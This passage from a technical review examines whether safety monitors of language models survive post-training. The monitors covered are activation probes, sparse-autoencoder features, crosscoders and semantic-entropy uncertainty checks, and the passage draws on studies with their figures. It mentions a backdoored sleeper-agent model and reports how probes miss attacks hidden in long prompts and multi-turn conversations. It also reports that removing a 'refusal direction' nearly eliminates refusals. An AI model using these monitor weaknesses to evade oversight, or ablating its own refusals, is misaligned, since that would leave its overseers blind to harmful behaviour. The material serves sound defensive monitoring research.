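One possible remedy is to read the model's activations instead of its text. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The original probe needed only two training examples, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. Wen and colleagues replaced its simple calculation with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance at identifying their own model's incorrect programs.

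The sleeper agent was a different model with a different kind of fault, so this failure does not show that reinforcement learning broke the probe. The sleeper agent had been trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and that trained response may leave a distinctive trace in the activations. The incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have left no such trace, in which case no probe could have detected them.

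## Probes and feature dictionaries that read activations

The probe that failed for Wen and colleagues was tested on a new model and a new kind of fault at the same time. To learn whether tuning itself breaks a probe, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change only the model. The cleanest test runs the same texts through the base model and the tuned model, so that only a representation shift can affect the probe. Probes trained on the base model have mostly kept working in these tests. A more realistic test adds a text shift by giving the tuned model new texts, such as chat conversations and its own replies. New texts degrade probes far more than tuning does, even when the model's weights do not change.

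### How a probe can survive a rotation

Tsatsos fits his probes by logistic regression. He first rescales each number in the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training prompts. The regression then finds one weight per number, plus an offset, that together make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. A prompt with rescaled activations x gets the score

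w · x + b

where w is the list of weights, b is the offset, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. At a score of 0, the probe puts the probability that the prompt is unsafe at 50%.

Suppose a linear probe reads activations made up of only two numbers, with weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = −1.5. A prompt whose activation is (2, 0) scores 0.5. If tuning moves the activation to (2, 5), the prompt still scores 0.5, because the second number has a weight of zero. In any number of dimensions, movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w.

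Tuning can also change where the two classes lie relative to each other. Tsatsos calls the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt the safety direction. The table shows two ways this direction could turn by 30 degrees, assuming each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| | Gap between class averages | Gap in old probe's scores | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, new probe |
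|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gap turns but keeps its length | (2.6, 1.5) | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gap grows sideways | (3, 1.73) | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the gap between the classes turns by 30° without growing, the old probe separates them slightly less well than before. If the gap turns by the same angle because it grows at right angles to the old probe's direction, the old probe separates the classes as well as before, but a newly fitted probe would do better. In both cases, the old probe gets cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation a new probe would get. Under these assumptions, the angle measures how far the old probe falls short of a new one, not how much its own performance has dropped.

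### The same prompts in changed weights

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the developer's own chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions ("How can I kill a Python process?") with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. He always tested a probe on prompt types left out of its training.

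The table compares the old probe with a new one trained on the successor. The last two columns give the old probe's separation as a share of the new probe's, first as predicted from the cosine and then as measured.

| Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Share predicted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 82% | 98% |
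| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 83% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 95% | 88% |
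| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 96% | 99% |

The old probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a set of prompts from other sources, where they had to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. AUROC changes on this test ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, with gains for all four chat models. New probes did better than old ones in every row of the table, so retraining would still have helped slightly.

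On the distilled models, the old probes kept between 6 and 16 percentage points more separation than the cosine predicts, possibly because real activations do not spread equally in every direction. In the example where the gap grows sideways, if prompts varied three times as much in that direction, a new probe could make little use of the extra gap. The old probe would then keep 98% of the new one's separation instead of 87%. The chat models show no consistent pattern, with results from 8 points above the prediction to 7 points below. Since the uncertainty on each share is between 8 and 19 points, the cosine is only a rough guide, and Tsatsos calls the comparison exploratory.

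Distillation also rotates directions that have nothing to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts. Distillation therefore appears to move activations in general, so a large angle does not show that training has changed how the model handles harmful requests in particular.

The thresholds transferred to the distilled models less well than the AUROC did. With the threshold at 0, the same probes flagged between 29% and 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and between 38% and 68% on the distilled models. The prompts were the same, so representation shift must have raised the scores. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed the extra false alarms and the need for a new threshold.

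None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. In all four families, though, activations rotated more in the distilled model, which had only been through SFT, than in the chat model, so a long round of SFT can move activations at least as far as a full post-training pipeline. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations hardly moved, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998 between old and new, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But those models were trained to reason, not to satisfy raters, and they changed too little to show whether probes would still work after a larger change.

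The most important limitation is that Tsatsos tested the probes only on prompts, not on the models' answers. He gave every model the bare text of a prompt, without the chat format that marks whose turn it is, so that base models and their successors would receive identical tokens. His results therefore support reusing a base-model probe on users' requests, though the effect of chat formatting is uncertain. They are not evidence about probes that read what a tuned model writes.

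### Truth carries over, but refusal does not

Probes for truth keep working after post-training about as well as probes for harmful requests do. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions after SFT and after full post-training in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their probe's weights are the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, so it needs no regression. The statements are short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India." They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

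The base model's probe was more accurate than the tuned model's own probe in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate, depending on the test set. The difference ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points on a version of Llama with SFT only, and from −0.2 to +4.7 on Mistral 7B Instruct. The SFT model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, and is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model, so comparing the two does not measure the effect of preference tuning. The result also applies only to statements that someone else wrote, not to falsehoods in a tuned model's own answers, which researchers can study only with examples from that model.

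Another experiment suggests why probes trained on the base model keep working after tuning. Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the tuned model while it judged whether a statement was true. The tuned model could almost always use them, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones. A base-model probe can still detect the representations it was trained on, but it will miss anything that exists only in the new ones.

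Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. To test whether this direction controls the model's behaviour, they removed it while the model responded to harmful requests and added it while the model responded to harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused.

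| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Removing it from the SFT model did not reduce refusals, but adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model's direction also had very low cosine similarity with the directions of both tuned models.

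This seems to contradict Tsatsos, who also subtracted average activations for harmless and harmful prompts and found rotations of only 17 to 35 degrees, but the two experiments test different things. A probe only needs activations that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a base model can have these without ever refusing. Steering works only if the direction affects whether the model refuses, and post-training may have built most of that mechanism. Du and colleagues also searched over layers and token positions for the direction that steered best, while Tsatsos compared the same tokens at the same layer. Du and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about using a base-model probe to predict refusals, but it is weak evidence against using one to detect harmful requests.

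Tuning also changes how confident a model is, and Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons". These neurons have large weights and mainly make the output distribution sharper or flatter, with little effect on which token ranks first. The ten clearest examples were largely the same in the base and tuned models, with similar weights, so they cannot explain the change in confidence. A monitor that read confidence from these neurons would probably miss the change.

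### Probes that read the wording

A probe that survives tuning is useful only if it detects the right thing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

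Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy here is the share of them that a probe caught at its default threshold. These low figures therefore do not mean that the probes did worse than guessing, because the scores may have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones and still fallen below the threshold. Similarly, Tsatsos's probes caught few toxic prompts on OR-Bench with a threshold from XSTest, although their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84. In practice, the probes in *False Sense of Security* would still have let most of the harmful prompts through.

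Wang and colleagues then looked for the features their probes relied on. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, usually above 95%. They also used a language model to replace each prompt's harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers had the same requests rephrased, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless, so the original phrasing had triggered the flags. Alarming words also triggered flags, and the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

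The training data are a likely cause. The harmful examples were mostly questions or commands in a particular style and the harmless ones were general instructions, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts, and his probes beat the best text-only classifier there by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On OR-Bench the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, so careful training data reduced the dependence on wording but did not remove it. The models did have the information needed to identify harmful prompts, because when Wang and colleagues asked three chat models whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% correct on every dataset.

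Post-training made little difference to the problem. Probes trained and tested on base models caught 33%, 47% and 46% of AdvBench prompts for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and probes trained and tested on the tuned versions caught 34%, 42% and 43%. Tuned activations were therefore no better for training probes, but the comparison doesn't test whether a probe trained on a base model works on its tuned version. The probes' dependence on phrasing is a risk for monitors of model outputs, because tuning changes a model's phrasing a great deal. A probe that had learnt the phrasing of base-model text could fail on a tuned model's text even if the weights of the model it reads had not changed.

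### Sparse autoencoders and feature drift

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabeled activations, so that a weighted sum of a few features approximates any activation vector. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with 65,536 features. Their encoder calculates a strength for every feature and sets all but the 100 largest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring this sum as close as possible to the original activation. Researchers then examine the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "Python programming".

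A labelled dictionary feature can serve as a ready-made probe. Tuning could harm such a monitor in two ways. The dictionary might no longer describe the model's activations, or it might still describe them while individual features respond to different texts than before.

Early evidence on whole dictionaries was encouraging. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at a middle layer of a chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. According to figures that Tsatsos quotes for Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. Both percentages look high partly because 0% is defined as the performance with the whole layer set to zero, which raises the prediction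 loss from 1.70 to 10.37 nats. But the losses with the two SAEs were also close, at about 1.80 and 1.79 nats, so the base SAE was almost as good.

One exception was the first Gemma 2B model, where SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions, whose weights differ more than usual. The other was a small group of tokens with extremely large activations, on which SAEs failed in all the models and which Kissane and colleagues excluded from their main results. These were under 1% of tokens, but they were mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text, and some monitors read activations at a line break or a formatting token. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations made it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million, including on the tokens with extremely large activations.

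Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on six base models and measured how much of the variation in activations each SAE failed to reproduce when the text or the model changed. Switching from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, with the conversations unchanged, added another 2% to 3%. Both changes had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 models. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

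Individual features were much less stable than the dictionary. The researchers ran identical web text through both models and selected the tokens whose activations had diverged most, between 13% and 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. The SAEs still described these activations fairly well, but with different features. Of all the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. A monitor that watches a single feature can therefore fail even while the dictionary remains accurate, because the feature labeled "harmful request" can stop responding to some harmful requests.

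In their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the base model and the 64 that did so in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%. A monitor that watched the base model's 64 features would have missed most of the features involved in the chat model's refusals.

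But the small overlap may make the effect of the changed weights look larger than it is. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat format and the base model's at a line break after the instruction, because base models have no chat format. Their comparison therefore changed both the weights and the surrounding text. Tsatsos kept the text identical and found much greater stability, although he measured a single direction rather than the activity of individual features.

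The choice of layer may also matter. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many passes. At five of the six layers tested, SAEs from the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version. At the deepest layer, the base SAE damaged the tuned model's predictions much more, especially on the model's own responses. Instruction tuning plausibly changes the last layers most because they are closest to the output. The study covers only one model of an unusual type, and linear probes may be less sensitive. Tsatsos checked every layer of his eight successors, using the safety direction itself as a simple probe, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.030.

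### Features that appear only in the chat model

If tuning does create new features, no probe or SAE trained on the base model could have learnt them. Researchers look for such features with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a crosscoder calculates one list of feature strengths for each text from both models' activations. Every feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If a feature is useless for the base model, its base direction should shrink to nearly zero, and the researchers classify it as chat-only.

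The original crosscoders penalised the length of every direction, which made some features shared by both models appear to exist only in the chat model. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 should have a base-model direction of length 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, leaving that direction out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Training therefore removes the direction, and the feature looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts. In a check on Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that the original method labelled chat-only also helped to explain the base model's activations, while most of those from the new method did not.

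The features that passed respond to things like harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. If these features are new, they are evidence against the idea that tuning mostly reuses old features. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different texts, so their results are also compatible with feature drift. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, another crosscoder study, reports that SFT reuses shared features and suppresses some that only the base model uses. A monitor built on a suppressed feature would stop raising flags.

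About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on chat-formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start of the user's turn. Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter by giving the chat model's later layers the chat activations at formatting tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed about half of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response. Much of what post-training changes is therefore concentrated in tokens that tests on bare prompts leave out. A base-model probe that works on bare prompts could behave differently on these tokens, so a developer should test it on formatted conversations before relying on it.

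### Long prompts and long conversations

Google's work on probes for Gemini gives the best evidence of how probes perform in actual use. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattacks, mainly on short prompts, and tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts and on conversations that become malicious over several turns. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the tests measure only the effect of the change in text.

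| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

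The linear probe that averages scores over all tokens missed nearly every attack in long prompts, because the ordinary tokens dilute the signal. If an attack has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe learns to give more weight to suspicious tokens, but the large number of ordinary tokens still diluted the signal.

Taking the highest score from any part of the prompt solves the dilution problem but can cause false alarms. If one ordinary passage in a million scores above the threshold, a prompt with 900,000 passages has a 59% chance of being flagged. The linear probe with the highest moving average caught nearly all the long-prompt attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests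 a probe that calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Although trained only on short-context data, it did almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, which cost 22 times as much to train.

The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks even though its training data included multi-turn examples, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the misses. The malicious purpose of these attacks becomes clear only gradually, and the probe processes ten tokens at a time, which may be too few to detect it. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which processes the whole conversation, missed 13.5%.

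Tuned models tend to write longer answers, so dilution could also weaken a probe trained on short base-model outputs. The effect should be far smaller than in Google's tests, since a chat answer is usually hundreds of tokens long, not hundreds of thousands. Kramár and colleagues monitored only inputs and suggested probes on outputs as future work.

Combining probes with a language model reduced errors further. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the test data, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. If tuning shifts the probe's scores, however, the range that counts as uncertain will be in the wrong place, and the probe will classify some cases it should have passed to Flash.

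## Uncertainty monitors that compare several answers

Uncertainty monitors treat disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of error, so they could miss errors when tuning makes the answers less varied. One recent study argues that this happens, but its figures show only the loss of variety, not how much error detection suffers. Other researchers have found that the best-known monitor of this kind works well on chat models.

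### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question, typically ten, changing only the random seed.
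2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate each group's probability p, either from the probabilities the model gave the answers or simply by counting them, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.
4. Flag the question as a likely error if the entropy is above a threshold.

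Suppose ten answers are grouped by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2. If each group's probability is its share of the answers, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The method targets confabulations, Farquhar and colleagues' term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method cannot catch errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learnt from its training data. Tuning could therefore cause the monitor to miss more errors by turning arbitrary errors into consistent ones.

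### Fewer distinct answers after tuning

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all ten answers to a question fall into one group. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and the main tests limited answers to 40 tokens. Liu's main grouping rule compares spelling rather than meaning, and joins two answers if at least 40% of the letter pairs found in either one occur in both. The table gives the results for 200 questions.

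| Model family | Stage | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 | Full recipe | 0.5% | 9.31 |

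The large change in Qwen3 is the combined effect of all its post-training. Qwen3's developers have not published an SFT-only version, so nobody can tell how much of the change comes from preference tuning.

Zephyr's stages isolate DPO, and Liu concludes from them that DPO is the main reason all the answers to a question fall into one group. However, DPO raised the number of such questions only from three to eight out of 200, which could be chance. The average number of groups fell about as much in SFT (0.65) as in DPO (0.62). In Tulu 3, the average rose again after SFT, when the developers added DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Preference tuning therefore had small effects in these two families, and in opposite directions.

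On 40% of the full set of 790 questions, the Qwen3 instruct model's answers all fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.500. This is true by definition for any model. The harm depends on how many of the shared answers are wrong, and there is none if nearly all of them are right.

Suppose the sampled answers form a single group, giving zero entropy, for the same share a of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, so even if the monitor ranks all other questions perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 1 − a + a²/2. This limit is 0.68 when a is 40% and 0.76 when it is 28.5%, but 0.96 at Zephyr's 4%.

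### Whether the lost variety was useful

Semantic entropy would be useless for finding errors in a model that answered at random, because the answers would vary on every question. The Qwen3 base model came close to this. Its ten answers to each question formed 9.26 groups on average, and its average entropy was 2.16 nats out of a possible 2.30, which left little room for wrong answers to score higher than right ones. Liu did not test whether semantic entropy predicted errors for any base model, so the study cannot show that tuning made the monitor worse.

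Earlier work shows that variation among a base model's answers can indicate when it is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, and found that semantic entropy predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, ten answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. This difference makes the number of meanings much more useful than it is when nearly every question produces nine or ten.

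In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This confidence was well calibrated for base models that answered directly, meaning that when, for example, 70% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time.

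Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agree, it could predict its training text better by making the majority answer slightly less likely in such cases. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Preference tuning has a different objective, so it does not create the same pressure towards calibration. In the Zephyr family, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This is good evidence that DPO itself can distort the information in repeated answers. However, the study measured calibration, not ranking, and a monitor can still rank questions well when its confidence is too high.

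Semantic entropy also ranks errors well on many tuned models. Farquhar and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct on five datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.79, with little difference between the families. Llama 2 Chat had been through RLHF, so preference tuning does not always destroy the signal. This average is not directly comparable with the 0.83 for OPT because the models, questions and tests of correctness differ. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) developed a variant that also accounts for uncertainty in token probabilities. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods across eight models, including base and chat versions of Llama 2.

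By contrast, Liu measured an AUROC of only 0.548 for semantic entropy on the Qwen3 instruct model. The AUROC was still only 0.572 on questions whose answers formed more than one group, which suggests that single groups were not the main problem. The dataset, TruthfulQA, is a likelier explanation. It asks about misconceptions that a model may repeat every time, and semantic entropy cannot catch such repeated errors. Nakkiran and colleagues also say they would not expect even base models to be well calibrated on TruthfulQA.

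Tuning may still make consistent errors more common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models make some errors with high certainty, even when certainty is measured by semantic entropy. It also found that certainty is a poorer guide to errors in instruction-tuned models, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### How length, grouping and precision affect the count

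Liu's single-group rates depend heavily on answer length. In a test of the Qwen3 instruct model on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Part of this fall occurs because longer answers differ more in wording even when they make the same point. The base model's rate stayed near 0% at every length, so the two models still differed at 200 tokens, but only because of four questions.

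The paper also reports a single group of answers on 33.5% of questions in a test with 200-token answers. This test used Mistral instead of Qwen3 and grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of their letter pairs, although the paper presents it as a larger repeat of the first test. With the letter-pair rule, Mistral had a single group on only 1.0% of questions. The paper's 0% for base models also comes from the letter-pair rule, so it isn't comparable with the 33.5%.

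For the Qwen3 instruct model, the choice of grouping rule changes the result by about a factor of ten.

| Grouping rule | Questions | Share with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer implies the other | 200 | 6% to 9% |
| Letter pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Letter pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Embeddings | 790 | 79% |

The first rule is the one in the original method. Liu argues that it is too strict, since two answers can make the same point with different details and so fail to imply each other. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar problem when their method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year. The embedding rule's results depend on which embedding model is used. On the same 50 questions, two embedding models put all the answers in one group 78% and 92% of the time, but their group counts for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu treats the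 two high percentages as independent confirmation. But a monitor has to identify which questions are uncertain, and the two models' results largely differed on that.

Liu advises against relying on sampling-based monitors when, for more than 5% of questions, all the sampled answers fall into a single group. This check is easy to run because it needs no labelled answers. But Mistral would pass it under the letter-pair rule and fail it under the embedding rule, and a high rate of single-group questions may only mean that the questions are easy. A small sample of labelled answers would show whether the single-group answers are wrong.

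Numerical precision is a smaller concern. Liu compressed both the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 to 4 bits per weight, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. In a check on 30 questions, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral both had a single-group rate of 6.7% at a letter-pair threshold of 0.7, but at 0.6 the rates were 63% for 4-bit and 27% for 8-bit. Mistral's rate in the main test was only 1.0%, even though that test used a looser threshold of 0.4 and loosening the threshold can only merge groups. The settings must have differed in some other way, so this check does not rule out an effect of precision.

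Operators can try to recover variety by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for the OPT base model, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. A tuned model may need a higher setting, but Liu found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-group rate only from 62% to 38%. Allowing longer answers may help more. On Mistral's 200-token answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 with the original grouping rule, compared with 0.51 on Qwen3's short answers, though the difference between the models could also explain this.

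### Why a single answer can still be informative

A monitor can also measure uncertainty within one answer by using token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. This requires access to the probabilities but no extra samples. On the questions where semantic entropy was zero, Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, which is weak but better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

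The formula for ideal preference tuning suggests how such a signal can survive. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers to each of two questions, and gives the more common answer a probability of 60% on the first question and 90% on the second. The reward model scores the more common answer 0.3 higher in both cases, regardless of which answer is right. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of that answer by e³, or about 20.

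| Question and model | Probability of the common answer | Chance that ten samples all give it |
|---|---|---|
| First question, base | 60% | 0.6% |
| First question, tuned | 96.8% | 72% |
| Second question, base | 90% | 35% |
| Second question, tuned | 99.4% | 95% |

After tuning, ten samples will usually agree on both questions, so semantic entropy will usually be zero for both. But the token probabilities still show that the model is less certain about the first question. If the two possible answers to each question differ at a single token, the entropy at that token is 0.14 nats for the first question and 0.03 for the second. A monitor can measure this difference from one answer, whereas comparing samples would require many more than ten. Averaging over the whole answer makes the difference smaller, which may be one reason why token entropy performed only modestly.

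Liu's explanation is different: DPO suppresses variety between answers far more than uncertainty within them. The Zephyr measurements do not support this. Token entropy fell 34% from the base model to the DPO model (1.18 to 0.78 nats), while semantic entropy fell only 13% (2.17 to 1.90). The two measures have different scales, so these percentages do not prove the opposite either.

Token entropy works better as a fallback for semantic entropy than as a replacement, because it also rises when a model is merely unsure how to phrase an answer. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for an entropy based on token probabilities that ignored meaning. A monitor could use semantic entropy when the answers differ and token entropy when they all agree.

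How well the fallback works depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the highest token entropy in an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72. When Liu kept only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2%. However, answer length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.85, and adding entropy improved this very little. Length is a risky substitute for entropy in a monitor that has to keep working after tuning, because tuning often changes how long answers are.

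Multiple-choice tests give stronger evidence that chat models' probabilities remain useful. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) recorded the probability that each of 14 chat models gave to the answer letter it chose. Most of the models were overconfident, but the more capable ones still tended to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.82 for the largest Llama 3 model, but only 0.52 for the weakest model, Falcon 7B. When wrong answers carried a penalty, a threshold for declining to answer substantially improved the models' scores, and 20 labelled questions were enough to choose it. Because Plaut and colleagues tested only chat models, their results do not show how much tuning had weakened the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

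### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A tuned model's confidence in its own answers can be a poor guide to how often it is right, as can a guard model's confidence in its verdicts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, a standard early reference for this problem, for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

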